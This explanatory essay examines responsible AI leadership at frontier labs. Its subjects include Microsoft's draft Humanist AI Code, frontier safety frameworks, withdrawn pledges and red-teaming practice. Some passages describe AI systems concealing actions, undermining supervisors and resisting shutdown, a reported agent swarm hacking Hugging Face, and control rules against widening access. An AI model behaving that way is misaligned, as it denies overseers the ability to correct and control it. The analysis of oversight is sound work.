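# Responsible AI Executives in Frontier Labs: What the Role Does and How to Judge an Appointment

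## What responsible AI leadership is and where it came from

Responsible AI is a company's programme of principles, rules, reviews and staff meant to keep its AI systems from causing harm. The senior manager who leads the programme is a responsible AI executive, whether the title is vice president of responsible AI, chief responsible AI officer or head of ethics. These posts attract most attention at frontier labs, the companies or company divisions that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day.

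At Microsoft, for example, chief executive Satya Nadella has spoken of "doubling down on our superintelligence mission", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence after Nadella once called AI*. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Suleyman, who runs the Microsoft AI division, describes its mission as building "the safest, most capable systems". The division's *Director*, an undated advert for a more junior job, mentions a "VP, Responsible AI" in passing.

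The name of a responsible AI post doesn't show what has changed inside the company. The company may have given someone the power to hold back a product that it would have released a year ago, or it may have given a new title to a lawyer who was already doing the work. Organisation charts also change quickly. The advertised director was to help govern Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and The Decoder reported that Microsoft was merging its consumer and commercial Copilot teams into one new organisation.

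### Four functions that titles run together

Much of the confusion comes from the word "responsible", which companies stretch over four kinds of work.

Responsible AI in the narrow sense deals with harm from products that people use or soon will: unfair treatment, loss of privacy, misuse by customers, and ordinary product failures. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a paper on regulation and the company's own practice, gives an example. Academic researchers had found that speech-to-text technology made nearly twice as many errors for some Black and African American communities as for white users. Microsoft staff re-examined the company's own speech products, brought in a sociolinguist, collected more varied speech data to narrow the gap, and wrote the lessons into the company's internal rules. The paper gives no error rates for Microsoft's products before or after these changes, so readers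 can't tell how well they worked.

Frontier safety concerns what a model can do, regardless of who the customer is. When OpenAI advertised for a "head of preparedness" in December 2025, chief executive Sam Altman described the problems the new hire would face (Fortune, 2025). They included giving advanced hacking capabilities to people who defend computer systems while keeping those capabilities from attackers. He also named the release of biological capabilities and the safety of systems that can improve themselves.

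The last of these leads to what researchers call loss of control. Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), described the worry in a September 2026 statement covered by Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*. Developers train models by rewarding them for good results, which encourages the models to maximise reward. In theory, a capable enough system could then have a motive to gather resources, conceal its actions and undermine the people supervising it. Christiano argued that if AI systems also take over AI research, their abilities could grow much faster than the means of checking them.

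Legal compliance means finding out what the law requires and making sure the company does it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* for 2025–2026 records that staff reviewed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting the company's internal AI rules, with over 80 employees from more than 30 teams taking part. Lawyers also work on individual launches. Ian Wilbur, a legal director at Google DeepMind, began managing Google's first dedicated AI legal team in 2018. He has led legal support for product launches and for internal ethics and safety reviews, according to the *Ian Wilbur* page of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance.

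Public policy is the company's dealings with governments. A typical task is drafting a proposal for legislation and arguing for it. In 2023 Microsoft proposed that a new government agency license highly capable AI models, and that operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids be required to build "safety brakes" into the AI that controls it.

A compliance team succeeds when the company breaks no law, but a lawful product can still do a lot of damage, particularly where few laws apply. IBM says few rules were specific to AI when it set up its ethics board in 2019, and the European Union did not propose its AI Act until 2021. A policy team succeeds when governments adopt rules that the company can accept. Neither result shows whether a speech product works for all its users or whether a model can help plan a cyberattack.

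Yet companies routinely combine these functions in one post. Tom Lue, a former general counsel of DeepMind, is now vice president of frontier AI global affairs at Google DeepMind, where he oversees the legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams, according to Stanford University's *Tom Lue* page. At Microsoft, Mike Jackson heads both AI governance and AI legal work and is interim chief digital safety officer, according to the Family Online Safety Institute's *Mike Jackson* page. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI has a global public policy team, and Microsoft's *Amanda Craig Deckard* page shows that the team's leader also sits on an expert group of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic body. Even OpenAI's preparedness job, the closest to a pure frontier safety post, covers harm to users' mental health, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*.

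There is a reasonable case for putting policy and safety staff under one executive. Policy staff who work beside the reviewers know which rules a company could actually follow, and a lawyer in charge of safety staff can tell them early what the law will require. The drawback is a conflict of duties, because an executive who assures a government that the safeguards are adequate may also manage the people whose job is to find where they fail. A joint title also hides how many staff do each kind of work. A company could double its "responsible AI" department by hiring lobbyists, and the reported headcount would be the same as if it had hired people to test models.

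### Principles, boards and offices

The post of responsible AI executive is recent and grew out of documents and committees. Microsoft dates its programme to 2016, when Nadella wrote an article arguing that the debate about AI should concern the values of the people and institutions building it. The company then formed the Aether Committee, whose researchers, engineers and policy experts advised on new developments. In 2018 Microsoft adopted six ethical principles and called accountability the bedrock of the other five.

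Principles of that kind are too general for an engineer to act on. In 2019 Microsoft created the Office of Responsible AI to coordinate the programme, and the office worked with other teams on a rulebook called the Responsible AI Standard. The standard breaks each principle into goals and each goal into required steps, and it matches tools to the steps. One goal under accountability, for instance, is that AI systems undergo an impact assessment. The office also took over the review of sensitive uses of AI from the Aether Committee, and was still running it in 2023. By then nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, and the work had managers, budgets and a place in the hierarchy. Natasha Crampton is now the company's chief responsible AI officer.

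Google reached the first stage at about the same time, publishing its AI principles in June 2018, but had trouble with the next. In late March 2019 it announced a council of outside experts to discuss hard cases, with no power to decide them. It dissolved the council in early April, after employees protested against the choice of one member. This shows how easily a company can withdraw a body that exists only at its own invitation, though it is little evidence of the quality of Google's internal reviews.

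IBM's board has lasted longer than Google's council. IBM gave it responsibility for "governance and decision-making in responsible AI", later renamed it the Responsible Technology Board, and has celebrated the board's fifth anniversary. IBM's board had a stated role in decisions inside the company, whereas Google's council was set up only to advise from outside, though two cases are too few to support a general rule.

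### Frontier safety frameworks

These early programmes judged a system by how it was used. That suits many products, such as facial recognition software, which raises different concerns when it unlocks its owner's phone than when it runs on a camera worn by a police officer on patrol. It suits a general-purpose model less well, because the developer can't list its uses in advance and some abilities would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands.

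From 2023 the leading labs began publishing a second kind of document, the frontier safety framework, which sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when they appear. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In each, the developer names a capability, such as substantial help in making a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests its models against that threshold. The developer commits to adding stronger safeguards before going further if a model reaches the threshold.

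The new documents led to new posts. OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in 2023 under Aleksander Madry of MIT, and later moved him to work on AI reasoning, as Mint reported. In February 2026 Altman filled the vacancy with Dylan Scandinaro (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). Scandinaro had been a member of Anthropic's technical staff and before that a product manager at Google DeepMind, so his background differs from that of the lawyers who lead many responsible AI offices.

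Oversight has also moved up to board level, partly under outside pressure. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's business. The Foundation links his appointment to the governance structure set up in the company's October 2025 restructuring, which included commitments made in connection with year-long reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

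A large developer may now have two programmes with separate histories, one for its products and one for its models' capabilities. A vice president of responsible AI may run both, or may have no say in whether the next model is too dangerous to release.

### Ethics washing, decoupling and costly signals

Critics have suspected these programmes of ethics washing almost since they began. Ethics washing means using the language or structures of ethics to gain trust or avert regulation without changing what the company does. In his 2018 essay *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, Ben Wagner raised concerns about this use of ethics as a substitute for law. His conditions for crediting a voluntary commitment included outside participation, independent oversight and a transparent procedure for decisions.

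The charge of ethics washing is hard to prove because it is partly about motive, and people can make it by reflex. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Elettra Bietti criticised companies that use ethics as a shield, but also criticised the habit of dismissing all ethical work in technology as a front. She held that moral argument is worth having even where companies abuse it.

Decoupling is an older idea from the sociology of organisations, and it does not require bad faith. It means a gap between an organisation's formal structures and its daily practice, or between its practice and the results it claims. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described the first gap in 1977. Organisations adopt the offices and procedures that society expects because these bring legitimacy, then shield everyday work from them because following them to the letter would get in the way. For example, a school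 appoints an anti-bullying coordinator, but teachers go on handling every incident themselves. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added the second gap in 2012. In this case, people follow the policy but it achieves little, as when every employee completes a course on fraudulent emails and as many people click on them as before.

Decoupling is usually a more useful concept for an outsider than ethics washing, because evidence about practice is easier to find than evidence about motives. In its latest report, Microsoft claims that it delivered responsible AI training to nearly 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers. If the figure is right, the company carried out its training policy, but that doesn't show whether the engineers then built anything differently. Microsoft also states in the report that it consulted more than 250 clinicians on Copilot Health, a service for health questions,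 before releasing it. That is more direct evidence about the product, and a list of what the company changed on their advice would be more direct still.

An announcement is also stronger evidence if an insincere company would find it too hard to imitate. An act that is informative for this reason is called a costly signal. The economist Michael Spence gave the classic account in 1973, using education as his example. An employer can infer ability from a degree, even if the student learned nothing useful, provided that less able people would find the degree much harder to earn.

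By that standard, appointing an executive is a weak signal. OpenAI's listing for the head of preparedness offered base pay of up to $555,000 a year, which a company training frontier models can easily afford, whatever its intentions. Power to delay a profitable launch would be harder to fake, because a company that cared only about appearances would lose money each time someone used it. Refusing business falls between the two. Microsoft reports that it turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras. It lost a contract, but probably not one that mattered much to a company of its size, and it chose which refusal to publicise.

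### Substance and positioning in one appointment

Most appointments are hard to classify as either real or cosmetic, because companies have commercial reasons to do some of the work properly. Positioning means presenting a company so that customers, regulators, investors or recruits prefer it to its rivals, and a company can do this by saying things that are true. IBM argues openly that "good governance is good business". It built a catalogue of AI risks into its commercial platform, watsonx, and also released the catalogue for free. The catalogue may both help engineers at other firms and sell IBM software.

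The Microsoft AI advert has the same dual character. The director is to work with the vice president on governance that fits Microsoft's principles from end to end, and also ensure that the process "delivers timely outcomes that meet Copilot business goals". The second duty is reasonable, because a review that never finishes is useless and product teams are likely to avoid one that ignores their deadlines. But the two duties will sometimes conflict, and the advert does not specify which should take priority.

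The effect of an appointment can also come to differ from the motive behind it. A company may create the role to calm its critics, then find that the holder takes the published principles seriously and quotes them in meetings. A sincere chief executive may appoint someone able but give them no staff. When Altman announced Scandinaro's appointment, OpenAI faced lawsuits over teenage suicides and complaints from former employees about its safety measures, so it had reason to repair its reputation. Altman also wrote, in the post that Mint quoted, that the company would soon be working with "extremely powerful models" and that changes would be needed throughout it. OpenAI could have wanted both to repair its reputation and to prepare for these models, and calling them extremely powerful also advertises them.

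Christiano's appointment is harder for a cynic to explain. Mint reported that he said publicly that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, and that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised the company's existing practices. A company that wanted only praise would have chosen someone else. But a known critic gives a board more credibility than an admirer could, so his candour also benefits OpenAI's reputation. He has a seat on the board of the controlling foundation, but is a non-voting observer on the board of the business.

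## Why competing companies advertise responsibility, and how to read the claim

A company that advertises its care for safety has several audiences in mind. A bank buying software wants to know that the supplier's AI won't leak its customers' records. A researcher with two job offers may want to know whether anyone will listen to her when a test goes badly. Some audiences can demand documents, while others see little beyond the press release.

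### What each audience offers and what it can check

For business customers, who bring revenue, responsibility is close to an ordinary product feature. On 17 November 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced an AI Transparency Initiative with more than 40 organisations, including Adobe, Mastercard and Volvo Cars. It concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a company's systems without a person approving each step. John Israel, who runs information security at KPMG International, said in the announcement that clients "shouldn't have to choose between innovation and safety". Microsoft conceded that customers can't use their existing controls to look inside a model or independently verify its account of what it did. It promised to build a remedy into its own products, producing records that customers could use in their security and compliance tools.

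Corporate buyers can check a lot because they have bargaining power. They can ask for test results, write audit rights into the contract and take their business elsewhere. But they mostly check whether the product is safe for them. A bank, for example, has no particular reason to find out whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen.

Regulators can offer companies lighter rules, more time to comply, or a hearing while the rules are still being drafted. They can read the routine reports that developers produce under the Hiroshima framework, a scheme that grew out of the G7, which answer a common set of questions about how developers manage risk. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is one example, and its first question is how the organisation defines and classifies AI risks. Common questions let officials compare companies, although the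 companies write their own answers. Officials can look beyond those answers where the law lets them demand internal documents.

A company sued over harm wants to show the court that it took reasonable care, and a record of reviews helps. The United States Sentencing Guidelines, which apply to companies convicted of federal crimes, let a judge reduce the fine if the company had an effective compliance and ethics programme. One condition is that a senior person has overall responsibility for the programme. Few disputes about AI are criminal, but the rule explains why a company's lawyers might want a named executive even if the appointment is never made public. Courts also have the best view of the facts, because the parties can obtain internal emails and question witnesses under oath. If that evidence shows that the company never used a safeguard it advertised, a customer may argue that it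 deceived buyers.

Investors want growth without scandals or lawsuits. When Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models in September 2026, Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%* put the share price and the safety rules in the same headline. The article gives no evidence that the rules moved the price, and it describes small investors' mood that day as "bearish". Investors can read a listed company's audited accounts and mandatory risk disclosures, and can sue if these are misleading, but the documents seldom list safety spending separately. An investor would learn more by asking what revenue the company has given up for the sake of safety.

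Recruits are scarce at frontier labs, and some of them care a great deal about safety. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) listed recruitment among the obstacles to his plans and ended with an invitation to apply for a job. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). A candidate can look for people like Coxon who have left, talk to future colleagues, read the contract for limits on speaking out, and ask how much computing power the safety staff get. Few other outsiders can ask such direct questions, though a candidate who badly wants the job may not press hard.

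The general public can offer a company goodwill but has the least evidence for judging its claims. Microsoft publishes a magazine, The Humanist Review (2026), whose second issue was out by November 2026 with contributions from economists, poets and Suleyman. Readers may come to connect the company with the word "humanist" well before anyone has tested a humanist model. The day after the draft code appeared, the blogger Manton Reece (2026) wrote that it was long and that he was still reading it, "but so far I like it". Most people will read less of it than he did. They can see how released products behave, but for anything else they depend on journalists, academics and former employees.

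### Reading a claim one sentence at a time

A public statement on responsible AI usually mixes several kinds of sentence, some precise and some vague. Hurried readers trust the vague ones because of the precise ones, so it helps to consider each kind separately.

1. Sort each sentence. A value statement is about what the company cares about. A promise commits the company to do something or to refrain from it. A process sentence describes what its staff do. Evidence is a result that someone outside could check.
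2. Ask who could show the sentence to be false. The answer may be anyone with an internet connection, a tester with special access, or only the company's own employees.
3. Ask by when. Without a date, the company can always reply that it is still working on it.
4. Ask what breaking it would cost. The price could be a fine, a lost contract, the departure of senior staff, or a bad week in the press.

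Suppose a restaurant puts up a notice with four claims. "Nothing matters more to us than your health" is a value statement that no customer could refute. "We will publish every hygiene inspection within a week" is a promise that anyone can check eight days after an inspection. "Our chefs check the fridges twice a day" is a process statement. Only the chefs know whether it is true, though it sounds more solid than the promise. "The inspector gave us top marks in March" is evidence, which the inspector can confirm.

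Statements about process need the most careful reading because companies write many of them and they sound like facts. Microsoft states in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) that it "strengthened pre-release reviews". This is probably true, but almost any extra step would make it true. It would count as evidence if Microsoft named a product that had passed the old review and failed the new one.

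### "Humanist superintelligence"

Microsoft AI is a good practice case because it made its largest claims to responsibility as it began competing to build the most advanced AI. Microsoft had long relied on OpenAI's models, under a contract that restricted its own pursuit of such AI. A new contract in October 2025 removed the restriction. On 6 November, Suleyman announced the MAI (Microsoft AI) Superintelligence Team, which he would lead, and called its goal "humanist superintelligence".

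He described systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", rather than a single unlimited system with a great deal of autonomy. The argument is that narrower systems are easier to align and to contain, meaning secure and control. This is a substantive design argument that engineers can dispute. But the first of his three examples was a very general product, an AI companion for everyone that would help people learn, get things done and feel supported.

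The post is mostly value statements. Its main evidence concerns MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system for medical diagnosis. Suleyman reported that it solved 85% of the case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved about 20% at most. If the comparison is fair, it shows that the system is good at diagnosis, but it is little evidence of whether people could control a more capable one. Suleyman openly acknowledged that nobody he had met had "a reassuring answer" on control. Yet later in the post he described an AI that "can't open a Pandora's Box", which can only be an aim, since by his own account nobody yet knows how to guarantee it.

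The name was also useful commercially. Microsoft was setting up a new team to compete with established labs, and the word "humanist" distinguished the team from them before it had a model to compare with theirs.

### The draft Code of Conduct

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a manual of some 37 pages on how its models should behave. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that the Code had been in development for five to six months, so work on it began before July, when a swarm of roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Microsoft published it two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set out a plan to slow AI development, when the press was giving safety a lot of attention. Suleyman told Reuters that the hack was "a warning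 shot". Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* applies the same words to the release of the Code, so it helps to trace a quotation to its fullest version before classifying it.

The Code takes precedence over the policies of the organisation that operates a model, and those policies take precedence over the user's instructions. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) describes two sets of rules that neither operators nor users can override. The Absolute Constraints forbid help with activities and material including biological weapons, offensive hacking, mass surveillance and child sexual abuse material. The Human Control Requirements say that a model must accept interruption, correction and shutdown. It may not set its own goals, widen its access, hide its actions from auditors or continue after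 its authorisation expires. If a model can finish a task only by breaking a rule, it should fail the task.

The news coverage quotes several passages word for word. Sorted by the procedure above, five of them come out as follows.

| Words from the Code | Quoted by | Kind | Who could show it to be false, and by when | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "People matter more than AI" | Reuters | Value statement | Nobody, ever | None |
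| "rejects the race to produce an all-purpose superintelligence that could evade safeguards" | Asianet Newsable | Value statement | Nobody, while Microsoft decides what "could evade safeguards" | Slight |
| "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability" | Asianet Newsable | Promise without terms | Employees who saw the decision; no date | Embarrassment, if one of them speaks |
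| "We reject the pursuit of legal personhood" | Reuters | Promise | Anyone who follows Microsoft's lobbying, from now on | Some loss of reputation |
| "not conscious", of Microsoft's models | Reuters | Worded as evidence | Nobody at present | None |

The third passage is the most interesting, because giving up capability would cost a competing company real money. A reader can't tell from it whether Microsoft has ever done so or ever will. One example would change that, such as a feature that Microsoft built, found too autonomous and withheld while a rival sold something similar.

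The promise about personhood is easy for Microsoft to keep, because it has no obvious reason to want legal rights for its models, and duties towards them would be expensive. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company concedes the science of AI consciousness "is far from settled", so its statement that the models aren't conscious is not an established finding, though it reads like one. Microsoft also defends its position on practical grounds, arguing that training a system to imitate consciousness makes it harder to control. Critics can dispute that argument even though nobody can settle whether the models are conscious.

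The shutdown rule is much more useful to an outsider than any of the five. Once Microsoft releases a model trained on the Code, a tester can give it a long task, interrupt it and watch what it does. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, Suleyman's division at Microsoft is preparing tests of this kind in a programme called Humanist AI Evaluations. The first version reportedly covers 15 behaviours, each split into smaller features that a grader can score. In one scenario, a user stops a file transfer halfway, and the model should halt without undoing the completed part on its own initiative. In others, a user seeks an emotional bond with the model or asks it to make a major personal decision for them.

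These tests aren't evidence yet. InfoCom reports that the examples in the appendix are synthetic conversations that Microsoft generated with its own model MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft also had not trained any of its current models on the Code. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft calls the document a "north star", not a guarantee of how its models behave now, and accepts that written objectives alone can't ensure alignment. This position is more believable than a guarantee, but it also makes failure easier to excuse, because if a future model resists shutdown, Microsoft can say it only described an aim.

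The rules also leave room for exceptions. Help Net Security reports that some authorised organisations, in fields such as national security and defensive cybersecurity, may need capabilities that the ordinary settings don't allow. Some exceptions are sensible, since people who defend networks have to study attacks. A regulator would want to know who at Microsoft grants them and whether anyone outside the company will see a list of them.

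The consultation produced the promises that are easiest to check. Microsoft invited comments for six weeks, until about 26 October 2026. It promised to publish what it had learned and a revised Code before the end of the year, and to use the revised Code to guide model development from 2027. It also asked respondents some good questions, including "Where is the language too loose to evaluate?" By mid-November neither the revised Code nor an account of the responses seems to have appeared, though the deadline had not passed. Readers can check whether Microsoft meets it, and can later compare the two versions to see whether the shutdown rule and the passage about compromising on capability have survived and whether the language is more precise.

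It is harder to check whether Microsoft then trains its models on the Code, because only people inside the company can see the training. Suleyman told Reuters that after the consultation the Code is "going to be used to train the models that we build", and whoever leads responsible AI at Microsoft AI will take on that promise.

### Pledges that companies withdrew

The fourth question in the procedure, about what a company would lose by breaking a promise, is easier to answer by looking at cases in which a company changed its mind.

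Google's AI principles of June 2018 listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons. Google had just decided not to renew Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, after thousands of employees protested against it. In February 2025 the company removed the list. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained the change in a post that also presented the company's annual report on responsible AI. They cited global competition for leadership in AI in a more complicated geopolitical landscape, and argued that democracies should lead and that companies should work with governments that share their values.

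Even if one accepts that argument, the change required little. The pledge had no end date and no outside party to it, so Google could withdraw it by editing a web page. It had some value during the more than six years it stood, because employees could cite it to their managers. But a customer or recruit who had relied on it had no claim against the company once it was gone.

Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A rewritten policy without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) covered the change.

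The reasoning is that if the most careful developer pauses and the others don't, the less careful ones will build the most capable systems, and the pause will have made nobody safer. That may well be right. But a company is most tempted to cut corners when rivals are close behind, and the new condition releases Anthropic from pausing in that situation. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it first published the policy.

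In terms of the four kinds of sentence, Anthropic replaced a promise with process and evidence, since the new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Outsiders may learn more from those reports than from an untested pledge. But they can no longer point to a line at which the company has said it will stop whatever its rivals do.

Neither company hid what it had done, and both gave arguments that a reasonable person could hold. When reading a new pledge, it helps to look for the terms on which the company may change it. Useful terms include a notice period, a vote by an independent board, or a contract that lets a customer enforce the promise. It also helps to keep a dated copy of the pledge.

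### The 2023 White House commitments

Two withdrawals are too few to show how often companies keep their word. A broader test became possible because leading developers made the same promises at about the same time. In July 2023, seven companies, including Microsoft, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Nine more had signed by the following summer.

Some of the wording was specific about who would act and when. Microsoft (2023) promised that for new and highly capable models it might train itself, "we will organize red team testing by one or more independent experts". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The experts would come from outside Microsoft, and their tests would cover dangerous capabilities and take place before release. By contrast, Help Net Security's account of the red-teaming planned under the Code mentions no outside experts.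 In 2023 Microsoft still relied mainly on OpenAI's models, so the promise required little of it. Now that it trains advanced models of its own, a journalist could ask which experts tested MAI-Thinking-1 and what they found. Microsoft might reply that the model isn't "highly capable" in the sense intended, or that it shares summaries only with "key stakeholders", a term that lets Microsoft choose who reads them.

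*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief could use stolen weights to run the model without any of the developer's controls. The average score for weight security was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

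A zero in this study means the researchers found no public disclosure that earned a point. A company may guard its weights well but describe none of its defences, and there are decent security reasons for saying little. A company with good writers could also score well for measures that work badly. The scores are therefore a better guide to how much an outsider could verify two years after the promises than to how safe each company is, which they measure poorly. For the average signatory, an outsider could verify about half of what the researchers looked for. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies making public commitments should also disclose, in a form others can verify, how they meet them.

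### Whether competition on safety raises standards

Advertising responsibility may be useful even when the motive is commercial. If customers, recruits and officials favour the company that looks safest, its rivals have to match it, and everyone's practice improves. Anthropic's leaders call this a "race to the top". Advertising also creates a record of promises, without which Wang and colleagues could not have graded 16 companies.

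Some of the history fits. Within eight months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks. It's hard to say how much of that was imitation, since the British government was also asking labs for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. In September 2026, as Herrera reported, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI's Sam Altman then pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Both are only promises so far, but outside evaluators with that much access could check many of the labs' claims about their processes.

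Microsoft's response was more guarded. Suleyman told Herrera that coordination "means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties", and that Microsoft was calling for it. He declined to say whether the company was involved in any upcoming safety pact. He also made the fair points that labs had floated embedded evaluators for years and that obstacles remained, including finding a neutral third party and agreeing on what the evaluators would do. In 2023, Microsoft had already accepted part of what he was calling for when it promised to have independent experts test its most capable new models for dangerous capabilities and to share summaries of the results. But tests before a release give outsiders a narrower view than the permanent access Amodei offered.

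Competition improves safety most reliably when buyers can compare how safe products are and would themselves be harmed by unsafe ones. Car buyers, for example, can compare crash-test ratings and could be hurt in a crash. Business customers are in a similar position with leaked records, so commercial pressure may well improve the features in Microsoft's transparency initiative. But the worst harms from a frontier model could fall on people who never bought anything, and no customer can inspect a model for those harms in advance, so competition may instead reduce safety. Suleyman himself described a collective action problem in which less safe systems might develop faster, which is close to the reasoning behind Anthropic's rewrite.

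An agreement among the labs would ease that pressure, but competitors who agree to slow down together may break American antitrust law. AI executives have suggested they would need the government's consent. When Herrera was writing, President Trump had just dismissed talk of AI doomsday as exaggerated.

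## What the job covers

A responsible AI executive and their staff have eight main duties, listed here in roughly the order they apply to a new product: writing an internal standard, classifying the product's risks, training the people who build it, commissioning tests, advising on its release, handling incidents afterwards, publishing reports and dealing with regulators. Each duty produces a document or a decision, but employees can produce nearly all of these without making the product safer. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, has a part in most of these duties, though groups outside her office do much of the work.

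### Writing the standard and classifying the risks

Microsoft updated its Responsible AI Standard in 2022 and added requirements for generative AI in 2023. Over the next two years it issued separate guidance on newer features, such as assistants that remember earlier conversations. In 2025–26 its staff rebuilt the Standard so that they could add rules for new dangers without rewriting the rest.

The new version of the Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds. The Deployer Chapter, the first of its kind, covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers to the public through its own websites and products. The core requirements for developers depend on whether a team is building a model, a platform on which customers build their own tools, or a finished application. Additional scenario requirements apply in particular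 cases, including frontier models and agents.

The Sensitive Interactions Policy is a new set of scenario requirements for AI that holds open-ended conversations and remembers its users. Microsoft says teams must use techniques that stop the AI from acting like a person and set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people.

A standard becomes a formality when a team can satisfy it just by writing a document, as with a rule to "assess the risk of emotional dependence." A stricter rule would forbid release if more than a set share of test conversations encourage dependence. Microsoft describes something closer to the second kind in its own use of AI. The team behind Ask Microsoft, an agent that answers customers' questions on the company's websites, halts deployment if results from automated tests of safety and fidelity to source material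 fall below a quality bar, though Microsoft doesn't state how high the bar is.

Classifying a product's risks produces a rating that determines how much scrutiny the product gets. In April 2025, before the new Standard, Microsoft described three categories of use. Restricted uses must follow specific limits set by the Office of Responsible AI, which Crampton leads. Sensitive uses could seriously affect people, so teams must notify the office about them. Unsupported uses are those the team can foresee but did not design or test the system for, or those it advises customers to avoid.

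A use counts as sensitive if it could have a major effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as when a system decides who gets priority for healthcare. It also counts if it could cause significant physical or psychological injury, or if it could restrict human rights, as cameras with image recognition might at a demonstration.

Microsoft employees now answer a few factual questions about their product, and software directs them to the relevant requirements. This is practical for a company that launches so many products, but the team that wants to launch supplies the answers, and it has less work to do if they indicate low risk. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to the process. An auditor could independently answer the same questions for a sample of products rated low-risk and compare the ratings.

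Advanced models go through a further classification under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company's frontier safety framework. It covers five dangerous capabilities:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with highly disruptive cyberattacks
- the ability to do expert-level work, including AI research, without supervision
- loss of control over the model
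- manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale

Microsoft defines low, medium, high and critical risk levels for the first three. A model is a medium risk for weapons if it gives someone with a relevant doctorate some help in developing a known threat. It is a high risk if it gives someone with an ordinary scientific education meaningful help in developing and delivering a known threat. Models rated high or critical need further review and stronger safeguards before deployment.

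Microsoft tracks loss of control and manipulation as capabilities, but it has no published thresholds for either yet, so no model can fail on them. It is still researching how to test for both before deployment and how much risk to accept.

### Training staff and commissioning tests

Training usually produces a record of who completed it. Microsoft reports that 99% of employees have finished the latest edition of Trust Code, its business conduct course, in which responsible AI is a prominent topic. More than 3,000 engineers attended its workshops on threat modelling for agents, which are closer to daily work. Threat modelling means listing the ways an attacker or a malfunction could make a system do harm. The best evidence that the workshops had an effect would come from comparing the threat models the engineers' teams wrote before and after them.

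Microsoft also appoints responsible AI "champions" in its product groups, who help their colleagues apply the Standard. Unlike an annual course, a champion can correct a mistake on the day someone makes it. How well this works depends largely on whether managers give champions time for the work or expect them to fit it around their ordinary jobs.

Testing should produce a report on what the testers tried, what went wrong and how far anyone can trust the result. At Microsoft, the risk rating also determines who does the red-teaming. Product teams generally red-team their own models and products, but the AI Red Team, founded in 2018 and independent of the product teams, handles those the company has designated high risk. So if a team rates its product's risk too low, no one outside the team may end up red-teaming it.

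Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about 50% more than the year before. The company also worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological and cyber weapons.

Testing a frontier model starts with a screening, in which staff give it benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in six general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. They do this during and after initial training, after later refinements and before deployment, and then at least every six months. A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, so staff must keep finding harder ones as models improve.

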